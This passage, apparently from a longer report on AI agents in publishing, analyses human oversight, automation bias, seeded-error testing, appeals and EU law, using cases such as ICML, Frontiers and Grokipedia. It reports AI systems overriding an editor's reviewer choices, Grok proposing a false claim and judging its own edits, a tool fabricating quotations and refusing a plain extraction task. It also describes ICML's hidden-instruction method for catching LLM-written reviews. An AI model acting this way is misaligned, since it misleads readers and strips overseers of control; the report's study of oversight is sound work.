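The website of *Structures in Service* names a retired engineer under "human oversight". She could have stopped the footbridge article but let it through. The company may want to tell Hanne Lund that its overseer made a mistake, and then replace the engineer. That would be fair only if the engineer had a reasonable chance of catching the error.

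### Three conditions for oversight to count

An overseer protects people from bad decisions only if:

- she has the time and knowledge to judge them;
- she has the power to change the outcome;
- there is a record of her using both.

Time is often the first limit on what human overseers can catch. Langari (2024), who edited a journal that received more than 10,000 submissions in a year, recalled that time pressure and unresponsive reviewers sometimes left decisions to the associate editors. Spending 15 minutes on each of 10,000 submissions would take 2,500 hours, more than one person works in a year at a full-time job.

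An overseer needs to understand both the subject and the agents. The engineer at *Structures in Service* knows bridges well but does not know how the source check works. Her power is also limited to individual articles, because the company decides which agents stay in service and how they word their alerts.

A record is necessary because an overseer with the time and power to act may still do nothing. A name alone does not show that anyone checked, whether it appears as an arbitrator's signature on an AI-drafted award or in a publisher's claim to the AI Act's exemption for reviewed text.

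Lack of time only partly excuses the engineer. If checking an accusation against its source takes 20 minutes, her nine alerts would have taken three hours, half of her working week. That would have left about eight minutes for each of the other 22 decisions, which is tight but possible. The bigger problem was that, according to the alert, an agent had already done the check.

### The moral crumple zone

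When an automated system fails, people often blame the person nearest to it, even when that person had little control over what it did. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and part of the reactor's core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. However, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that helped start the accident, but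 had kept the reactor running.

With the footbridge article, the words "source confirmed" misled the overseer much as the full tank misled the operators, and the company already knew about the fault, as the plant's managers had.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Any failure after that counts as the pilot's, even if the handover made it likely. The editor agent's alert was also a handover. If the company checked only whether the agent had sent the alert its instructions required, it would find no fault with the agent and have only the overseer left to blame.

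Blame does not always end up there. In the 1980s a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could have known only from patients' reports of pain. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had spent months on the causes and had blamed the manufacturer.

The overseer at *Structures in Service* falls between these cases. Like the plant operators, she had misleading information about a system that others had set up. But she faced no emergency, had access to page 41, and could easily have stopped the article. She also knew that she did not understand the source check, and should have asked what "source confirmed" meant. She therefore bears some responsibility, though much less than the company, which knew about the fault and kept it from her.

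A reporter looking for someone to blame would still find her first, because the website names her and does not say who is responsible for the content. She will become a moral crumple zone if the company tells Lund that a human reviewed the alert but doesn't mention the January test. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often people become one.

### Why people accept wrong answers from machines

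Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. It can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The overseer made the first kind of mistake when she accepted "source confirmed". An overseer would make the second kind if she overlooked Lund's name because the first reviewer agent had not mentioned it.

Experts can also be swayed by wrong advice from an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue images first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI about whether a measurement lay above or below a threshold. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The 38 new mistakes were about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was wrong in only some assessments, so the rate at which experts gave in to wrong advice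 must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. The overseer could accept the alert without any work, but questioning it meant finding and reading a public inquiry's report.

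An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, comes closer to editorial fact-checking. Participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, about 30% of which were wrong. The team randomly gave each participant one of three aids:

- the full article;
- the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer;
- an explanation, written by a language model, of why the answer was appropriate.

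People who saw the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more wrong answers. There was some evidence that this problem was worse for complicated answers, for which the full article may be the safest aid.

The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. The researchers used a fairly small model and told it to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes refused. A model told to look for faults might help people more. But the second reviewer agent also confidently justified a false claim in its verdict on Lund, so the experiment is a reasonable approximation of what went wrong at the journal.

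*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a study in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw no explanation. It also cites a study in which a language model's fact checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

These findings support the earlier suggestion that reviewer agents should quote the passages behind their verdicts. Even a passage from the four-page summary, which named no one, should have made the overseer suspicious.

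A second remedy is to make people judge before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found this reduces over-reliance. The overseer could read an accusation and its source, record her view, and only then see the agents' reviews. This would take too long for all 31 decisions but might be worthwhile for the nine accusations.

### Errors that are too rare to notice

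People are worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students judged whether white blood cells in images were cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. When cancerous cells were more common, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

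Adding checkers did not solve the problem. The researchers combined the answers of up to seven students by majority vote, and at 10% the group missed more cancerous cells than a single student did. This is the reverse of the jury theorem result from an earlier section, because a majority vote increases errors when each voter is wrong more often than right. If three people independently miss 51.1% of the targets, a majority of them will miss 51.6%.

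Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform that pays prizes for labelling medical images. Participants labelled a mix of unlabelled cells, a fifth of which were cancerous, and cells with known answers. After each known cell, they learned whether they had been right. When half of the known cells were cancerous instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled ones too, but also raised more false alarms.

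Asking some participants to estimate how likely each cell was to be cancerous also helped. Their estimates were systematically too low, so the researchers used the known cells to correct them. Correcting both the individual estimates and the group averages lowered the group's miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. An overseer could similarly record how likely she thinks an accusation is to be wrong, though a small journal might need a long time to collect enough known cases to correct her estimates.

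Unlike spotting an unusual cell, checking a citation can be done by following a procedure. The rarity of errors is more likely to affect whether an overseer opens the source than whether she recognises a wrong name in it.

The overseer had learned not to follow up alerts like this one, because none of those she had checked in the past year had led to a correction. But if she had checked 20, and 2% of such alerts point to a real error, she would have had a 67% chance of finding nothing. Her experience was therefore weak evidence that the alerts were safe to ignore.

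### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. The last group generally calls for overseers who can override the system, understand how it works and avoid depending on it.

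Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight then makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Police officers in London overestimated the accuracy of a facial recognition system's matches by a factor of three. American judges often override software that estimates a defendant's risk, but tend to do so in ways that increase detention and racial disparities. Training and explicit instructions to verify do not eliminate automation bias, and explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

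These findings suggest that oversight shouldn't be measured by counting overrides. An overseer may almost always agree with the system because it is usually right, yet some official guidance would treat her as a rubber stamp. If she has to meet a target for overrides, she may start replacing good decisions with bad ones.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get the public's approval before starting. If an algorithm needs frequent human correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

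The evidence is weaker for editorial work than for police and courts, because an editor can look up who approved a bearing, while a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. Green also mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Yet his main recommendation fits *Structures in Service* well, because the company announced human oversight on its website without ever testing whether the overseer could catch anything.

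*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, which found that 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results.

Rules for human overseers work better when they specify what to check. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a human to verify the cited authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. An overseer can follow that rule and a court can tell whether she did, but neither is true of an instruction to provide "human oversight".

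### Testing an overseer with seeded errors

Planted errors, also called seeded errors, can test overseers as well as agents. Suppose a journal's agents make 1,000 decisions a week and one overseer spends two minutes on each. This takes her about 33 hours, most of a working week. The journal secretly adds 30 errors, and she finds 15.

Her estimated catch rate is 50%. Because 30 is a small number, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 67%. If the agents err in 2% of real decisions, they make 20 errors in an average week:

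| Catch rate | Real errors caught per week | Real errors missed per week |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (low end) | 7 | 13 |
| 50% (estimate) | 10 | 10 |
| 67% (high end) | 13 | 7 |

The journal would wrongly publish or reject roughly 500 papers a year even with a human checking every decision. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either way would require nearly 100 seeded errors, which would take just over three weeks at the same rate.

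The journal must also count false alarms, since an overseer who stopped everything would find all 30 seeded errors. If she wrongly stops 3% of the 980 sound decisions each week, she raises about 29 false alarms alongside ten real catches. Only one stop in four is then justified, and her colleagues might soon begin to ignore her.

These calculations assume that seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. If a journal plants absurd claims, it will overestimate how well its overseer catches real errors. The journal should instead copy mistakes its agents have made, such as attributing a decision to the wrong engineer. It should use invented people in the planted texts and remove every one of these texts before publication, including any the overseer missed.

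Seeding also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because 30 extra errors raise the share of the overseer's cases that contain a mistake from 2% to almost 5%. The field experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests that people miss fewer real errors when they see more known ones and get feedback on them. Her catch rate could therefore fall once the test ends. The simplest solution is to keep seeding permanently and tell her the result after each case, so that the test also trains her.

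The journal could catch more errors in the same 33 hours by choosing which decisions she reviews. Suppose it could identify 200 risky decisions that contain 16 of the 20 errors, giving her ten minutes for each decision. If that raised her catch rate to 80%, she would catch about 13 errors instead of ten, but nobody would review the decisions containing the other four. The gain depends largely on how well the agents identify their own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach the same reliability, one needed a human to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

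At one seeded accusation a week, *Structures in Service* would need more than six months to get 30 results. The company would learn faster by giving the overseer the 40 articles from its January test. It could also have shown her the source checker's six mistakes, which would have taken an afternoon and taught her what to look for.

### How ICML punished reviewers who used language models

A seeded error tests whether someone can do the job. ICML, the machine learning conference mentioned earlier, hid something in papers to test whether its 2026 reviewers had kept a promise about their use of language models. It assigned each reviewer one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both were acceptable.

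The organisers explain their method in Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*:

1. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and randomly chose two for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. Human readers would not normally see it.
3. They searched the Policy A reviews for the phrases. A person then inspected each match to make sure that the reviewer was not simply reporting the hidden text.

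The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was below one in ten billion. The organisers later calculated a 0.0001 probability that they had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review.

ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total, by 506 reviewers, and removed them. For 51 of these reviewers, more than half of their reviews contained the phrases, so ICML deleted the rest of their reviews and dropped them from the pool. The heaviest penalty fell on reciprocal reviewers, who were designated on a submission to review other papers in return. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, linked to 398 of these reciprocal reviewers.

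The true number of violations was probably higher, because the trick was easy to defeat and people learned of it early in the review period. It mainly caught people who gave a model the whole PDF and copied out the answer. Even then, the models in ICML's tests did not always follow the hidden instruction, though most did so more than 80% of the time.

The evidence that these reviewers broke a rule they had accepted is very strong, so removing their reviews seems fair. Rejecting their papers is harder to defend. The threat of rejection may encourage authors to choose a conscientious reciprocal reviewer, but a paper's other authors could lose months of work because of a review they didn't write and had little control over. The 108 flagged reviewers who were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission lost no paper under this rule, even if they had done the same thing.

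ICML used hidden instructions itself, although it treats prompt injection, such as the hidden messages to AI reviewers described earlier, as an abuse that can lead to "cascading desk rejections". Its own instructions were harmless to authors, since ICML asked for two odd phrases and not a particular verdict.

ICML did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Some of those reviews may have been better than the ones it kept. The sanctions therefore concern honesty and are weak evidence of whether the reviewers could judge a paper.

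### The Frontiers editor who resigned

Michael Okun, a neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham, resigned as an associate editor of *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* because he believed he had lost the power that went with the role. *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns* (Singh Chawla, 2026) reports his account.

In May 2026 Okun invited about six experts to review a manuscript on networks of neurons. Before any of them accepted, the publisher's AI system, AIRA, began inviting other people. Two of them accepted, and according to Okun neither had relevant expertise. The journal told him to ignore AIRA's invitations and continue with his own. When one of his experts accepted, AIRA cancelled his remaining invitations.

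Okun asked the journal to switch the system off and was told this was impossible. He announced his resignation on 10 June. In a statement reproduced in NeuroDojo's *Frontiers bypasses editors for algorithms* (2026), he called the process "a rubber-stamp machine designed for volume and profit, not quality".

Frederick Fenter, the publisher's chief executive editor, replied that editors can pause invitations at any stage, but acknowledged that nobody had made this clear to Okun. He announced an internal review of the breakdown in communication. He stressed that a human editor always decides whether to accept or reject a paper. According to his figures, the time to find reviewers had fallen by 30% in a year, and 80% of handling editors found the automation helpful.

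A second editor, Shuzo Sakata, said that AIRA had invited another reviewer after he had already decided to reject a manuscript. Several other editors reported no such trouble, though some had handled few papers. Two editors' accounts don't show how common the problem is, and neither do the publisher's satisfaction figures, because most editors could be happy with a system that occasionally overrules them.

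If a pause button existed but the editorial office did not tell Okun about it, he still could not use it in practice. Fenter's point about the final decision is only a partial answer, because an editor who decides on the basis of reviews from the wrong people has formal control over the outcome but much less control over the evidence. The overseer who saw only "source confirmed" was in a similar position.

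Okun told Singh Chawla that a fully automated process could be acceptable if publishers disclosed it and did not "just slap someone's name on it". He withdrew his own name by resigning, which prompted the internal review after his private complaints had failed. Few overseers have that much leverage. If a retired engineer quietly left *Structures in Service*, there would probably be no review.

### Being able to defend a judgement

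The ICML method detects the use of language models, but a reviewer can use one and still do the job properly. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that institutions should worry more about "unowned judgment", which no accountable person or institution will stand behind. A reviewer may take an objection from a model if she has assessed it herself, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. She should not submit an objection or a score that she cannot explain.

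Ye proposes that institutions identify the points where someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, answer challenges and take responsibility for corrections. In peer review, these could include assessing novelty, identifying the main weaknesses and making the final recommendation. In journalism, they could include deciding how a story interprets its sources.

Ye's standard and ICML's Policy A can lead to opposite results. A reviewer who forms her own opinion and has a model correct her grammar breaks Policy A but meets Ye's standard, because she can defend every judgement. A reviewer who copies a colleague's opinion without understanding it doesn't break Policy A, but she fails Ye's standard because she can't defend that opinion.

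Ownership is harder to check than a hidden phrase. Ye's position paper includes no experiment and no procedure for testing whether someone owns a judgement. An editor could call a reviewer for ten minutes and ask about one of her objections, and her answers would be difficult to fake. Doing this for a random sample of reviews might be enough to discourage people from signing reports they do not understand.

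Ye also warns that punishing disclosure makes people hide what they do. He cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often kept their use of AI private because colleagues might consider it lazy. ICLR, another machine learning conference, allows more openness. Its reviewers must disclose their use of language models and are responsible for the output, according to the conference's account of its 2026 policy. Disclosure will still be rare if reviewers expect editors to discount any report that mentions AI.

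At *Structures in Service*, nobody had taken responsibility for the judgement that Lund had approved the bearing, just as nobody had signed for the article in Floridi's sense. The company could require her explicit approval for any accusation against a named person. Her approval would then mean something, although articles would sometimes have to wait several days for it.

### Publishing reviewers' names

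The Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would put reviewers' reputations at stake. Under its tentative rules, reviewers stay anonymous while they assess a paper. If the journal accepts the paper, it names them by default, though editors can grant permanent anonymity in unusual circumstances. One reviewer also writes a public assessment of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, which the reviewers can sign.

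If the journal rejects the paper, the reviewers' names stay secret. This protects junior researchers who criticise powerful colleagues, but it also gives reviewers who fear embarrassment a reason to recommend rejection. The authors may publish the review discussion if they think it was unfair, but the journal admits that reviewers could still unjustly block good papers and remain anonymous.

The journal also plans to pay most reviewers $500 to $2,000 per paper, which should help with the problem of time. In its sample scheme, a reviewer of a 20-page paper earns a base of $500, another $500 if the review is excellent, and $100 for each week it arrives before the four-week deadline. The bonus for an excellent review is therefore larger than the bonus for an early one, provided that the editor can recognise excellent reviews.

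Reviewers for the Alignment journal may use any AI tool, but they must disclose its use and answer for every claim as their own judgement. The journal may also give them an AI report on the paper, but only after they have submitted their own reviews, so that it does not anchor their opinion.

The journal's planners describe a large experiment at ICLR in 2025 that gives the same sequence some support. An AI agent read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately sent suggestions to the humans who had written them. About 27% of the reviewers revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons evaluators preferred the new version 89% of the time. The agent mostly looked for vague or unprofessional comments and points that the paper had already answered, so the result is stronger evidence that reviews became clearer than that decisions improved.

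Publishing names would have given Lund someone to ask. The effect on overseers depends on what else the institution publishes about them. Listing the engineer under "human oversight" exposes her to blame. If the journal also stated that she works six hours a week and sees no source documents, readers could judge how much to rely on her oversight.

### What should cost an overseer the role

An overseer can lose the role because she behaved badly or because she is not good enough at it. In either case, the institution should first make sure it did not give her an impossible job.

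| What an inquiry finds | What should follow |
|---|---|
| She recorded checks that she never made | She loses the role, because nobody can rely on her record |
| She gave a check to a chatbot after agreeing not to | She loses the role if she hid it or did it repeatedly; a warning may do for a single admitted lapse |
| She knew that an agent was faulty and told no one | It counts against her, unless the institution had ignored earlier reports |
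| She misses most seeded errors despite enough time, clear alerts and training | She moves to other work, without blame |
| Her queue was too long for careful checking | It counts against the institution |
| The institution hid a known fault or gave her misleading information | It counts against the institution |
| Software overruled her, or nobody told her how to stop it | It counts against the institution |

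A lawyer who cites a case that does not exist belongs near the top of the table. *GauntletScore* mentions a lawyer fined $5,000 for this by a California appeals court. Lawyers choose what to file, know how to look up a case, and are the only ones who can submit their filings. Their control matches their responsibility much better than the engineer's did.

A single missed error, even a serious one, is weak grounds for dismissing an overseer. An overseer who catches 90% of errors still misses one in ten, and how serious her worst miss is may be luck. The institution should look at her results over many cases and pay particular attention to serious accusations.

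The company can also test whether replacing the engineer would help. It could give her queue from that week, with the same alerts and six hours, to several other structural engineers who have not heard about Lund. If most also let the article through, the fault lies in the job, and a new overseer would probably repeat the mistake. If most open page 41, the company has a better reason to doubt her.

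Good results should earn an overseer more authority. If she regularly caught seeded errors without stopping many sound articles, the company could let her suspend an agent, insist on seeing every test result, and hold any accusation until she had read the source. If she did poorly, the company could first shorten her queue or improve her alerts, then have a second person check her work, and remove her only if she still did not improve.

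On the facts so far, the engineer should keep her role. She made one poor decision based on misleading information, and there is no sign that she lied or ignored a fault she knew about. But the company should not settle this alone, since blaming her would be the easiest explanation to give Lund. Someone independent should review the January test, the alert and the overseer's hours before deciding who was at fault.

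## How decisions are contested, corrected and withdrawn

Deciding how much the overseer was at fault will not remove the sentence about Hanne Lund. Her complaint is still in the general inbox of *Structures in Service*. The editor agent sorts that inbox, so a person may not read her complaint for weeks.

### The steps of a complaint

For a complaint to correct a mistake, five things have to happen:

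1. The people affected learn of the decision and the reasons for it. Authors usually get a letter, but journals rarely warn the people an article accuses. Lund found out from a client.
2. They can object, and a person reads the objection. A small journal could simply publish an email address that no agent sorts.
3. Someone independent of the first decision examines the objection.
4. That person can order a remedy, such as a correction, a withdrawal or a fresh review.
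5. The correction reaches the people who relied on the error.

The third step is the hardest for a small institution. Törnberg recommends independent appeals against agents' decisions, but warns that an appeal can repeat the original bias if it isn't independent. A second agent on the same model would not be independent. At Redazione Zero, the publisher who wrote the agents' rules also decides objections, and the Agentic Journal of Political Science mostly tells rejected authors to resubmit or go elsewhere. *Structures in Service* could pay an outside engineer by the hour to decide complaints, and this one could be decided quickly because the answer is on page 41.

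Before it decides on a complaint, the company should also hide the disputed sentence and add a note that the journal is checking it. Hiding one sentence for two days does little harm if the complaint turns out to be wrong. Withdrawing every disputed article would make the journal easy to silence, because people sometimes complain to suppress true criticism.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

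The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 turns most of these steps into legal duties for companies that carry other people's content.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information that users provide | Give reasons to a user whose content the service removes, demotes or otherwise restricts, and disclose any use of automated means |
| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public | Run a free electronic complaint system, open for at least six months after each decision |
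| 21 | Online platforms | Engage with a certified, independent dispute body if the user chooses one; its decision does not bind either side |

Suppose the consultant had posted his claim on a large social network instead. Lund could report it as illegal, and the network would have to tell her what it decided. If it left the post up, she could complain under Article 20, which covers people who report content as well as those who post it. If it took the post down, it would have to give the consultant its reasons, and he could complain too.

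A platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint contains sufficient grounds, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Article 20 also bars platforms from deciding complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". Decisions must be made "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", according to the copy of the act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

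It is unclear how much those staff have to do, and the answer could mean an enormous amount of extra labour for platforms. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues from the article's wording that they may supervise at a high level without examining every complaint. The wording allows that reading, but the article requires supervision of the decisions, not just the software, and someone who only watches monthly totals has little influence on any particular decision. On the looser reading, a platform could meet the rule with an overseer who knows as little about each case as the one at *Structures in Service* did.

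Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to a body outside the company. If the body finds for the user, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. A user who loses does not normally have to reimburse the platform. But the platform can refuse to follow the decision, and the user then still has to go to court.

### When a score amounts to a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals a different right. They may refuse to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their view and contest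 the decision.

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold these scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her only in broad terms how its scoring worked, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

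The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people subject to such decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

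The reasoning fits Lund's case quite well, since both the editor agent and the overseer relied heavily on the source check. The article itself fits less well, because the source checker assessed only a sentence, and a court might decide that the journal's decision was about a text and not about her. A researcher who loses a grant because officials followed an AI reviewer's score would have a stronger claim, because that decision is about her own application and could end her project.

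The SCHUFA ruling would matter more to journals if they bought source checks from outside companies. A checking company could not then assume it was safe just because the journal made the final decision. At *Structures in Service*, one company runs every step, so it cannot shift responsibility to another.

### Editorial bodies outside these rules

Most of the institutions in the earlier sections fall outside at least part of this law:

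- Journals and news sites that choose what they publish are not, for those articles, storing content on a user's behalf. The Digital Services Act's complaint rules therefore probably do not cover Redazione Zero's stories or the footbridge article. A comment section below a newspaper's articles does not normally make the newspaper a platform either.
- Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are exempt from Articles 20 and 21. They must still give reasons under Article 17. The five-person company behind *Structures in Service* would be exempt even if it ran a platform.
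- Journalism and academic writing have special treatment under the GDPR. Each EU country must provide exemptions where they are needed to protect freedom of expression, and these can remove some or all of the rights described above.
- An arbitration body that drafts awards with AI is not hosting anything. A losing party has to challenge the award in court.

There are good reasons for these exemptions. A state that could order a newspaper to justify each editorial choice would have a powerful way to harass it. But the exemptions assume that an editor has chosen the text and can answer for it. When an agent makes the choice and the publisher only collects complaints, the publisher is still exempt even though it does little of an editor's work.

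Even the duty to provide a human contact may not help Lund. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires intermediary services to offer users a way to communicate that does not rely solely on automated tools, according to Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. An inbox that only an agent reads would not meet this requirement, but the journal is probably not an intermediary for articles it selected itself.

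### Grokipedia: asking the author to correct itself

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, relies on one AI system for nearly everything, including handling complaints. Grok, the company's language model, writes the articles or adapts them from Wikipedia. Readers can highlight a passage and suggest a change. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grok then accepts or rejects the suggestion and explains why. On Wikipedia, by contrast, people can make changes directly and other people can reverse them.

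Readers can easily object to a Grokipedia article, but Grok, rather than a person, reviews the objection. Anyone can see the suggestions for an article and the outcome of each. This is an improvement since November 2025, when PolitiFact found no way for readers to view past edits. In the first months, the median time to a decision on a suggestion was about three minutes, much faster than at journals.

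Grok decides which suggested edits to accept, but it is not an independent judge, because by early 2026 it was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. This figure comes from an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, reported in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from humans. The similar rates are mildly reassuring, but they don't show that Grok treats both fairly, because its own suggestions may be better or worse than the human ones. Some of Grok's suggestions were certainly bad. One day after the release of files about Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him.

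DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 Grokipedia pages and found no decisions after late April. Before that, Grokipedia had approved 76.5% of factual suggestions. By August, 13,002 suggestions were stuck "in review", and they found no sign that spam had overwhelmed the system. People whose articles contained errors could still request corrections, but the system was no longer processing them.

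The record of earlier decisions had changed too. After a mass rewrite of the articles in March, the software could no longer find many of the passages that readers had highlighted, and it relabelled accepted suggestions as "rejected". DiResta and Robertson checked ten early suggestions about the actress Prunella Scales, all originally approved. Nine now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include their content. Anyone calculating Grok's acceptance rate from the live site would therefore get it wrong. A log should record each change as a new entry and leave the old entries unaltered.

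Grokipedia began processing edits again in late September 2026, and ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reports a redesigned page of live edits. Fear's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia gets a scholarly makeover* says Grok still vets the contributions. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* describes a small test by The Verge after the restart, in which Grokipedia accepted a suggestion to add a video game's release date, while a request for a new article about a Meta chatbot went into review. Adding a release date is a very easy correction, so the test is weak evidence of how Grok would handle a disputed accusation.

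Studies of Grokipedia's sources suggest that many articles need checking. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared its citations with Wikipedia's list of sources that editors have judged unreliable. Among articles without the licence notice that marks text adapted from Wikipedia, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Two things could bias this comparison, but neither easily explains a thirteenfold difference. The list reflects the views of Wikipedia's editors, which Musk created Grokipedia to escape, and longer articles have more chances to cite a bad source.

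In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. He found no errors in Wikipedia's much shorter article, though he thought it missed important parts of his career. Each suggested correction to Grokipedia applies to a particular passage, so fixing all 32 errors would presumably take him many requests, and the system that made the mistakes would decide each one.

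Errors can also spread from one AI system to another. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and other AI systems. Correcting Grokipedia may improve later answers, but it doesn't help people who have already read a wrong one.

### How Ars Technica answered for false quotations

Ars Technica's retraction in February 2026 is a useful contrast because people handled every step. In its coverage of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer software maintainer discussed earlier, the site had quoted him saying things he never said. Futurism reports that Shambaugh pointed this out himself.

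The article appeared on 13 February. Two days later the site replaced it with a note from its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), Fisher apologised, acknowledged that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, and said publishing them broke the site's rules. He added that a review of recent work had found no other cases.

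The reporter, Benj Edwards, gave most of the explanation. He was ill with a fever and tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused because the post discussed harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with paraphrases, which he mistook for Shambaugh's words and did not check against the blog. He also said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, was not involved in the mistake.

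Ars Technica later dismissed Edwards. He could have prevented the error much more easily than the overseer at *Structures in Service*, since he chose the tools, had the original text in front of him and knew that language models invent things. It is fair that he bore some of the consequences. But his account also raises questions about the newsroom, such as why a feverish reporter was finishing a story and whether anyone else was supposed to check quotations. Fisher's statement that this was an isolated incident does not answer them. At the end of February the site said that it had finished its review, would not discuss personnel, and would publish a guide to its use of AI.

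The correction was fast, clear about what had gone wrong, and issued by someone with the authority to do so. But Ars Technica investigated itself, and the visible penalty fell on one employee. The site also took down the whole article. That may have been sensible when nobody could be sure how far the problem went, but readers lost the accurate parts too, and anyone who had copied false quotations would need to know exactly which ones to remove.

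### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

An institution with a working appeal system may want to use the results of appeals to measure how accurate its decisions are. Suppose agents make 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. People appeal ten of the wrong decisions and 40 of the correct ones.

| | Appealed | Not appealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Correct decisions | 40 | 910 | 950 |
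| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

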